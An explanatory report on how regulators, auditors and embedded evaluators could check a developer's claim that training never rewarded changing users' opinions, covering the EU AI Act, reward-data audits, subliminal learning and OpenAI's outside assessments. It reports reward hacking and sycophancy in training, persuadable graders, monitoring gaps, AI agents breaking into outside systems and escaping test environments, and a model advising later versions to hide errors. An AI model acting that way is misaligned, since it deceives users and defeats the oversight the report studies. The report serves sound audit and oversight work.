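| Document | Who may read it | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training methods, design choices, data, and what the model is designed to optimise for |
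| Information for downstream companies (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own products | The model's uses and technical features, and the type and origin of its training data |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | Kinds and sources of training data |

The phrase "what the model is designed to optimise for" in Annex XI comes closest to a duty to disclose rewards. A company that gave its chatbot a point whenever a simulated voter switched sides would have to document that, because it designed the model to earn those points. The word "designed" makes the duty much weaker for accidental rewards. If the company's raters had preferred the one-sided referendum reply because it had persuaded many of them, the company could truthfully write that it designed the model to give answers that people prefer.

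The Act treats the most capable models as posing systemic risk. For these models, Annex XI also requires developers to describe how they adapted the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two documents unless their models fall into this group.

The public sees none of the technical documentation. Developers provide it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that build products on the model receive the shorter list of information in the Commission's *Annex XII*, which omits what the model is designed to optimise for. An organisation that put the chatbot on its website would therefore have no right under this article to learn how the developer had rewarded the model.

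The EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply, includes a standard form for the documentation. Under its transparency chapter, signatories commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it up to date (European Commission, 2025). In the field for the training process, developers give a general description of the main stages and of what the model is designed to optimise for. They do not have to attach their graders' instructions or any reward data, but they must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could therefore compare what a company wrote before and after a complaint.

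The code's safety chapter also requires signatories with the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting people's beliefs on a large scale. A developer might therefore measure how persuasive its model is, but the result wouldn't show what the developer had rewarded during training.

The summary of training content is the only one of the three documents that anyone can read. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had not published one by March 2026. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, and four passed their review, including those of Hugging Face and the Swiss developers of Apertus. OpenAI has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2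 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty to publish.

OpenAI says there that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the document covers versions that did not exist when OpenAI wrote it. Even a perfect summary would tell readers little about rewards, because lawmakers wanted it mainly to help copyright holders and others with an interest in the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between a policy's goals and the disclosures it requires a "specification gap". A list of data sources can show that a company trained on user conversations, but not which conversations scored well.

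### Penalties for false statements

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request.

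Fines for incomplete answers matter because completeness is the hardest part of the chatbot company's claim for outsiders to check. If the Commission asked for every stage of training and the company left one out, the company could be fined even if the rest of its answer was accurate.

How much a fine deters a company depends on its chance of being caught. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the company thought there was a 5% chance that anyone would discover a hidden training stage, the expected fine would be at most €30 million, which might be less than it spends on a single training run. Better detection would therefore make the documents more trustworthy even if the fines stayed the same.

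In the United States, the most relevant laws are two from California. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including data used for fine-tuning. The summary may list preference data as a dataset, but the law doesn't require the developer to explain what the raters rewarded. The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion, so a false statement about rewards for changing political opinions would usually fall outside the prohibition.

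Such a statement could still expose a company to lawsuits and regulatory action if it conflicts with what the company says elsewhere. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, point out that opponents can now compare each record a company files under these laws with what it tells investors, customers and the public. A company that advertised its chatbot as never rewarded for persuasion, but told regulators that it optimised for donations, would have given opponents evidence to use against it.

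### The case for documentation

Checking a claim about training through documents takes little effort compared with other methods. Blankvoort and colleagues note that small teams of open-source developers managed to publish adequate summaries, so well-funded companies should be able to as well. The chatbot company must already know which graders it ran, and listing them would take its engineers days.

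A written statement also gives insiders something specific to contradict. Suppose a company has told the AI Office that no grader scores users' opinions, and an engineer finds one that awards extra credit if the user "comes round by the end". The engineer then has evidence of a misleading statement to a regulator. If the company had never described its rewards, the discovery would be uncomfortable but might not show that the company had said anything false. EU rules protecting whistleblowers cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. However, the engineer has to recognise the problem, which is much less likely when a reward model has learned to favour persuasion from thousands of separate ratings.

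Liability can also discourage companies from writing anything precise. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits have made companies more secretive about training data, and that reporting risks may expose them to more lawsuits. A cautious lawyer would probably prefer "we train our models to be helpful" to a list of graders, because almost nothing found in discovery could prove the vaguer statement false. Regulators can counter this by asking narrow questions whose answers could be proven false, such as whether any reward in any stage of training used a rating from someone who had discussed a political topic with the model.

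A careful and sincere answer may still be wrong, because the people who write it may not know what every grader rewarded. A signed document shows which claims the company was willing to be held to, but checking whether those claims are true requires examining the rewards themselves.

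## Auditing reward data, reward models and graders

Suppose the chatbot company gives an auditor everything it has on its rewards: the preference data, the reward models, the graders' prompts, the training code and a log of every score. The auditor has to find out whether any score was higher because a user had changed their mind. Companies seldom give outsiders this much access, but assuming it shows the most an audit of rewards could establish.

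### Listing the rewards and reading the instructions

The auditor begins by listing everything that scored the model's outputs or selected its training examples. Persuasive wording can't affect the score from a program that compares an answer with a key, so the auditor can check those programs quickly and spend more time on the rest.

| Source | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| Human raters | Every version of their instructions, the pairs they compared, and a code identifying each rater |
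| Reward model | Its weights and the preference data behind it |
| Language-model grader | The full prompt and the exact model version |
| Program | The code and the answer key |
| Filter on training examples | The rule, and the examples it removed |
| Teacher model | The teacher's own training record |

The auditor needs to see the removed examples because it can't tell what a filter favoured from the kept examples alone. If the company kept 9,000 conversations out of 200,000, the auditor has to compare them with the other 191,000. The auditor can also check the list against the training code by looking up which function or model supplied the reward in each run and asking about any that the list omits.

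Rater instructions and grader prompts are usually short enough to read in full. A line giving extra credit if the user "comes round by the end" would be enough to show that training rewarded changing users' opinions. Vaguer wording, such as asking for the answer that is "more convincing" or that "resolves the user's doubts", helps the auditor choose which scores to examine more closely.

However, instructions do not determine what raters reward. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared two public preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The answers in Community Alignment came from a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values,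 and differed more in content. Raters can express a preference for one-sided advocacy only if some pairs contain one answer that advocates and one that doesn't, so the auditor needs to know how the company generated the answers.

### How many conversations to read

Next, the auditor reads scored conversations. Let *q* be the share of offending episodes, meaning conversations that scored higher because someone's opinion changed. A random sample of *n* conversations misses all of them with probability

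*(1 − q)ⁿ*.

A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires this to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln (1 − *q*), or about 3/*q* when *q* is small.

| Share of offending episodes | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to review 30,000 conversations at two minutes each. Even a share of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 offending episodes in a run with ten million scored conversations, and the company's statement would be false.

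The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every offending episode in the sample. If they recognise only a fraction *s*, the chance of finding none rises to (1 − *sq*)ⁿ, so an auditor who spots half of them needs about 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000. False alarms also add work. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three offending episodes, but an auditor who wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would have about 300 more to investigate.

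Targeted search can greatly reduce the reading. The auditor might search for conversations on moral or political topics in which the user's last message contradicts their first, or in which the user writes something like "you've changed my mind". Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is offending, and the search returns 1% of all conversations and catches 80% of the offending ones. Then 1 in 125 of the results is offending, and a random sample of 373 results has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the search would miss a grader that rewarded opinion change in some form the auditor hadn't thought of, so it makes sense to read a random sample of all conversations as well.

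Looking late in a training run also helps, because a model learns to produce more of whatever earns reward. In experiments reported in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the share of outputs that appeared to exploit flaws in a reward model grew during training, reaching 26% in a test of sycophancy and 42% in a test of cheating on coding tasks.

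Auditors can't identify some offending episodes by reading them, however carefully. When a voter switches sides and gives the reply a thumbs-up, the transcript doesn't show whether the voter would have given the same rating without switching. Reading more transcripts doesn't help, so the auditor has to compare scores across many conversations.

### Estimating whether changed minds raised the score

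One way to make the comparison is a regression, which estimates how the reward varies with several things at once:

*r = α + β Δb + γ a + δ ℓ + ε*.

*Δb* is how far the user's opinion moved, *a* is the accuracy of the reply, *ℓ* is its length and *ε* is everything else. The coefficient of interest, *β*, is the extra reward associated with a larger change of opinion among replies of equal accuracy and length.

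Leaving out accuracy could make an innocent reward look guilty. Imagine that 80% of users who changed their minds gave a thumbs-up, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Now suppose that accurate replies get a thumbs-up 85% of the time and inaccurate ones 35%, whether or not the user's opinion changes. If 90% of the replies that changed minds were accurate, but only half of the others were, the two rates come out at exactly 80% and 60%:

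0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60

The whole 20-point gap comes from accuracy, and *β* would be zero. On a question like assisted dying, the auditor can hold constant only the accuracy of a reply's factual claims, such as how many doctors must approve a request.

Opinions are harder to measure than accuracy, because most companies don't ask users what they believe before and after a conversation. The auditor would have to estimate users' opinions from what they wrote, and errors in those estimates tend to make the effect look smaller. In a simple regression, if half the variation in the auditor's measure is random noise, the estimate of *β* will be about half the true value. A result near zero is reassuring only if the auditor can show that the measure works, for instance by checking it against the views some users reported themselves.

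A positive *β* is not proof either, because a very clear reply might both change minds and please users who would have been just as pleased without changing their minds.

Where a grader or reward model scores whole conversations, the auditor can test directly whether the user's opinion affects the score. They take a conversation that ends with the user writing "I'll vote yes, then", change that message to "I'm still voting no", leave the chatbot's replies untouched, and score it again. If the score falls, it depended on the user's opinion, which is what the definition of a reward for opinion change requires. The auditor can't repeat this test on a thumbs-up that a real user has already given, so for those ratings the regression may be the best evidence available.

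### Finding out what raters preferred

A large preference dataset contains too many pairs to read, and it records which answer the rater preferred but usually not why. Researchers have built two tools that summarise the reasons in plain language.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ask a language model to propose principles that would explain each of the raters' choices, such as "select the more polite output". Their method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps the best as a short "constitution" for the dataset. To check that the constitution reflected the data, they reversed the choices in a dataset of 648 pairs, so that the worse answer usually won. A language model with no constitution agreed with 34% of the reversed choices, and one that followed the constitution agreed with 61%.

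Movva and colleagues convert the text of each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtract one list from the other and train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length fixed. Predicting preferences from the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also matched 60% of the explanations that raters had written for their own choices, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

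Both tools can show whether raters liked one-sided answers. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that asserting a definitive opinion lowered an answer's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, but declining to express a view lowered it by 14. In data from Reddit, being definitive and unqualified raised that chance by 8 points. Findeis and colleagues found that answers taking a definitive stance without nuance won 57% of the relevant comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, but only 49% in PRISM. Raters' preferences vary so much between datasets that public data can't substitute for the company's own.

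Neither tool measures whether a rater's opinion changed, so a preference for definitive answers is only a reason to investigate further. Movva and colleagues found that answers in Community Alignment lost 34 points for mentioning environmental sustainability. The topic was irrelevant to those prompts and the raters were mostly centrist or left-leaning, so the penalty is weak evidence of political opposition. The tool also doesn't control for accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate the ratings and their text representation was unlikely to capture it.

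Rare preferences can disappear from the summary. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues left out that filter when they looked for biases, but they generated their candidate principles from only 1,000 pairs. A sample of that size has less than a 10% chance of including a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 pairs. Averages can also hide minority preferences. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor should therefore fit the regression separately for individual raters where there is enough data, in case a few of them consistently rewarded answers that persuaded them.

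These summaries work best for a preference that many raters share, such as the one for the persuasive referendum reply. An auditor who finds such a preference can measure its effect by changing the data and retraining the reward model. Movva and colleagues did this with votes against answers that refused harmful requests. Reversing the 1,000 clearest cases raised their reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities did not get noticeably worse.

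### Testing the reward model on matched pairs

A reward model will score any text, so the auditor can write pairs of replies to test it. Both replies in a pair might explain that the proposed law requires two doctors to approve each request, but one ends by pressing the user to change their vote, while the other ends with a neutral sentence of the same length. The auditor writes several hundred such pairs on different topics, with the persuasive replies split evenly between the two sides.

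If the reward model doesn't care about pressure, the pressing reply should win about half the time. With 400 pairs, chance alone would typically move the result by about 2.5 percentage points. A win rate of 52% would therefore mean little, while 60% would be hard to explain by luck. The size of the difference matters too. In the standard formula for training a reward model on pairs, a score advantage of *d* corresponds to a probability of

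*1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)*

that raters prefer the reply. An advantage of 0.2 corresponds to 55%.

Reward models have other biases that could produce the same result. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which raters sometimes favoured assertiveness or correct grammar over truth, and a reply that presses the user is usually more assertive. To separate these explanations, the auditor can vary the user's starting opinion. If the reward model scores pressure higher when the user already agrees, it may simply be rewarding flattery. If it scores pressure higher by the same amount whatever the user believes, assertiveness is the likelier cause. If it scores pressure higher only when the user disagrees, that is the strongest sign that it rewards changing users' opinions.

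Even then, the raters behind the reward model may have liked the pressing replies without changing their own opinions. To find out, the auditor could ask new raters for their opinions before and after showing them a sample of the original pairs.

The auditor can also look inside the reward model for preferences they hadn't thought to test. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a sparse autoencoder to the inner layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that most raise or lower the reward.

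### Training a model to find the flaws

In Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues automate the search for flaws that allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. They train a language model, the Hacker, to get the highest score it can from a fixed reward model. They also train a small classifier to distinguish replies that deserve their scores from replies that exploit a flaw. The Hacker receives extra reward when the classifier mistakes its replies for good ones, and the classifier keeps training on the Hacker's latest exploits.

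The classifier works from the reward model's activations, the numbers the network computes just before it produces a score, rather than from the text of the replies. Beigi and colleagues tested it on 500 good replies and 500 exploitative ones, all with high scores. The reward model gave the two groups almost identical averages, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the good replies 0.78 and the exploitative ones 0.34. The classifier separated the two groups most, at 0.89 and 0.21.

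A developer can then use the classifier during training to reduce the reward for suspicious replies. When users disagreed with its correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 34.1% of the time before RL, 67.6% after ordinary RL, and 36.4% after RL with the classifier. The model trained with the classifier was almost as helpful as the one trained with ordinary RL.

The method requires the reward model, access to its activations, the preference data and enough computing power to train against the reward model. Beigi and colleagues say it is therefore best suited to open models or training pipelines that the user fully controls. It may not work if the developer kept updating the reward model during training.

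The method also has a more basic weakness when used to check the chatbot company's statement. It treats the answers raters preferred as examples of good replies, after checking them against a separate quality measure for each task. If raters preferred replies that had changed their opinions, and no separate measure penalised this, the classifier would learn that changing people's opinions is part of a good reply. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by the preference data itself. They tested it on sycophancy, length and coding, but not on persuasion. For sycophancy, they tested whether a model gives in to users, which is almost the opposite of persuading them.

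An auditor could still use the Hacker by training a small model against the company's reward model on political questions and measuring whether its replies shifted simulated users' opinions more as its score rose. If so, the reward would favour persuasive replies, although the auditor would still have to find out why. In one of Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a Hacker rewarded only for cheating on coding tasks saw its sycophancy rate rise from 36.2% to 58.7%. A behaviour can therefore become more common in training without being rewarded itself.

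### Graders that can be persuaded

A persuasive argument can mislead a language-model grader even if the grader's prompt mentions only accuracy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, and that a model in training can learn to exploit them.

The auditor can test for this with questions that have known answers. They give the grader wrong answers with confident, detailed justifications and right answers in one plain sentence. They can also add a paragraph to a correct answer that praises the answer's rigour but adds no evidence. If the grader scores the persuasive wrong answers higher, or raises the correct answer's score when the praise is added, its scores depend on persuasion. The auditor should repeat the test on every version of the grader, because a developer may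 have replaced it several times during training.

Whether such a grader makes the company's statement false depends on its role. If it plays a voter and gives a reward when that voter's mind changes, the chatbot has been rewarded for changing a simulated person's opinion. If it only marks answers and scores persuasive ones too highly, no real or simulated user has changed their mind, and the company could argue that its statement is still true. But the chatbot would have learned to persuade the grader, and what it learned might also work on users.

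The auditor's tools have the same weakness. Findeis et al. and Movva et al. both use language models to label answers, and an auditor would probably use one to estimate how far users' opinions moved. If the chatbot's arguments influence that model's output, it might overestimate how much they persuaded the user. It would be safer to show the model only what the user wrote, then have people check some of its estimates.

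### Training data written by another model

Reading the data may not be enough if another model wrote it. Suppose the company first trained a teacher model with a reward for changing opinions, then trained the chatbot on a million worked maths problems written by the teacher. The problems contain no politics or persuasion, and every answer is correct.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that data like this can still carry the traits of the "teacher" model that generated it. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted sequences and trained a copy of the original model on them, and the copy became much more likely to prefer owls. The effect also occurred with code and with written reasoning about maths problems. In one experiment, a student model trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning became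 misaligned, although the researchers had kept only correct answers and reasoning that looked harmless. Neither manual inspection nor language-model classifiers reliably found the hidden traits in the data.

The main condition is that teacher and student come from the same base model. Numbers written by a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano transmitted the trait to students built on the same model, but not to students built on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem does not imply that any particular trait will become noticeable.

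*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in *Nature* in April. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers cautioned that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that more complex ones need further study. A learned habit of persuading people would be a complex trait.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one setup, a student trained on data from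 a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when they were missing, compared with 9% for the original model. They couldn't test whether this explains the effect in the OpenAI models from the original study, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the main result but reports a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks tested. In text summarisation, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method for detecting and blocking the transfer of a trait, tested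 on a small Qwen model whose traits came from written instructions.

Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal from its faithful paraphrases of other texts. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. A shared base model may also matter less for prose than for numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which natural-language data transmitted a trait between models with different architectures.

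*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's. An auditor who tests the chatbot only for the teacher's trait could therefore miss a different one that it picked up.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it. An auditor of the chatbot company should therefore examine the teacher's rewards as thoroughly as the chatbot's own. The auditor should also record whether the two models share a base and whether the company trained all of the chatbot's weights, since both seem to affect the risk. If the teacher came from another company, the auditor may not be able to examine its rewards. The statement that no stage of the chatbot's training rewarded opinion change could then be literally true because only the teacher received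 such rewards, even if the chatbot inherited what the teacher learned.

### What a clean result supports

An auditor who finds nothing could sign a statement like this: "We read 30,000 conversations drawn at random from the supplied logs and found no reward for opinion change. If we recognise such rewards reliably, we can be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the conversations in those logs. With accuracy and length held fixed, scores did not rise measurably with changes in users' opinions, and the reward model did not give higher scores to replies that press users to change position." The statement should also give the smallest effect that each test could have detected.

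That statement covers only the records the company supplied. The auditor can check whether a log looks complete. If a run had 2,000 training steps, with 512 prompts per step and eight replies to each prompt, its log should contain 8,192,000 scores, and a shorter log would need an explanation. But this check works only for runs the auditor knows about. If the company left out a run, including its code, its log and its entry on the list of rewards, every test described here could give the same results.

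## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance of learning about a training run missing from the records. An engineer might mention it in conversation, or they might notice a log entry for a checkpoint that appears on no list. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arranging for outsiders to work on their premises, and one of the first assignments is to check a claim about what training encouraged.

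### What the companies promised

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal records and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts the security incidents that preceded these pledges. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

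Later that month, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Checking claims about training also requires evidence from earlier in development. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need training data and logs to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

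More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they expected of the companies in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
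- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should not depend on staying in favour.
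- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The last condition matters most for the chatbot company's statement. A senior employee trying to find every reward the company had used could search the code, look up old runs and ask colleagues what was missing, but an evaluator who sees only the runs the company selects cannot.

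### Two visits to OpenAI in the summer

Outsiders had worked inside OpenAI before the pledges. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research went there to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

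This is some evidence that working inside a company helps evaluators get complete records. The researchers could see that transcripts were missing, ask for them and come back. But they were investigating an attack that OpenAI already knew about, and they could spot gaps because they had partial records. A training run that left no trace in those records would have been much harder to notice.

The team also had too much material to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong.

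In a separate trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued them stayed there. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring.

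OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether a finding was missing. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

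### Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's training

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a different task. The details below come from the announcements as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
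| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six is to work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, the first of which resembles the chatbot company's statement:

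1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Subversion here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening controls on itself or later models. UA.News describes a case that OpenAI had already reported. During training, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

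For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo relevant code and training data, selected checkpoints from public and unreleased models, and records of changes OpenAI made to training after it noticed a problem. It also promised to show Apollo the results of RL runs, including rewards and any available written reasoning. Evaluators could use these materials to look for episodes in which the model hid an error and check whether those episodes scored higher than similar ones in which it admitted the error. They could then give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after that part of training to see whether the later ones hid errors more often.

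OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI approved, although it can suggest others. WXPR reports that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. Formal conversations go on the record, and the team works on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae.

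Apollo plans two public reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

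For example, suppose an engineer at the chatbot company tells evaluators about a two-day run that rewarded a model for winning over simulated voters, but the company has deleted the logs and refuses to confirm the engineer's account. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators couldn't publish the account, but they could report that the company had declined to confirm something relevant and that they could not establish completeness. Readers would at least know not to treat the result as showing that nothing was wrong.

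*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting on AI evaluations, lists six kinds of information that readers can look for in reports like Apollo's: who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what resources they could use, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Apollo has committed to publishing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. That would be a large improvement on the summer trial, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

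### What would carry over to opinion change

Apollo's claim is about subversion, so a finding in OpenAI's favour would not show that training never rewarded changing users' opinions. A model can persuade users to vote yes without working against its developer, particularly if the developer chose to reward it for doing so.

Much of the method would still apply. Evaluators could ask successive checkpoints the same questions about assisted dying, note when the replies became more one-sided, and then examine the rewards given during that part of the run. Records of changes to training might show that someone had noticed the problem and altered a grader. Interviews would also help, because the person who wrote a grader's instructions might remember why they included extra credit for a user who "comes round by the end".

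Other parts of the method would need replacing. OpenAI is giving Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but monitors built to catch a model hiding its errors probably wouldn't flag a polite conversation after which a voter switched sides. The model's written reasoning may also be less useful. It may reveal a plan to evade a control, but a model can learn to give one-sided answers from thousands of thumbs-up ratings without ever reasoning about anyone's opinion.

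The evaluators would also need to look outside the RL run. If a reward model supplied the scores, they would need the preference data used to train it to find out whether raters had favoured answers that changed their minds.

An embedded team staffed like Apollo's, with six people working for four months, would have about 3,800 hours. If the team did nothing but read and divided its time equally among the four claims, it could read for about 960 hours on each. At two minutes per conversation, that is 28,800 conversations, slightly fewer than the 29,956 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a reward that occurs once in 10,000. Records of AI agents doing long tasks take far longer to read, and the team also has to run tests, interview staff and write reports. It would therefore have to rely on targeted searches and AI assistance, as METR and Redwood did in the summer.

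None of the four assessments OpenAI announced is specifically about rewards for persuasion, sycophancy or engagement, but Apollo Research makes a general argument for outside reviews of training runs that would apply to all three. An independent reviewer can examine a developer's confidential records and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing its methods. The reviewer can also build specialist knowledge by working with several developers, though Apollo notes that this requires such reviews to become normal practice.

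### The dispute over what Apollo may examine

Critics objected to the terms as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Old messages could be more useful than formal documents for auditing rewards, since engineers often discuss a surprising result before anyone writes it up. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

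OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. thezvi writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who remember them may be more reluctant to tell an evaluator about an undisclosed training run.

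In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as "part of one model's training", according to Infobae, citing TechCrunch. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' goals.

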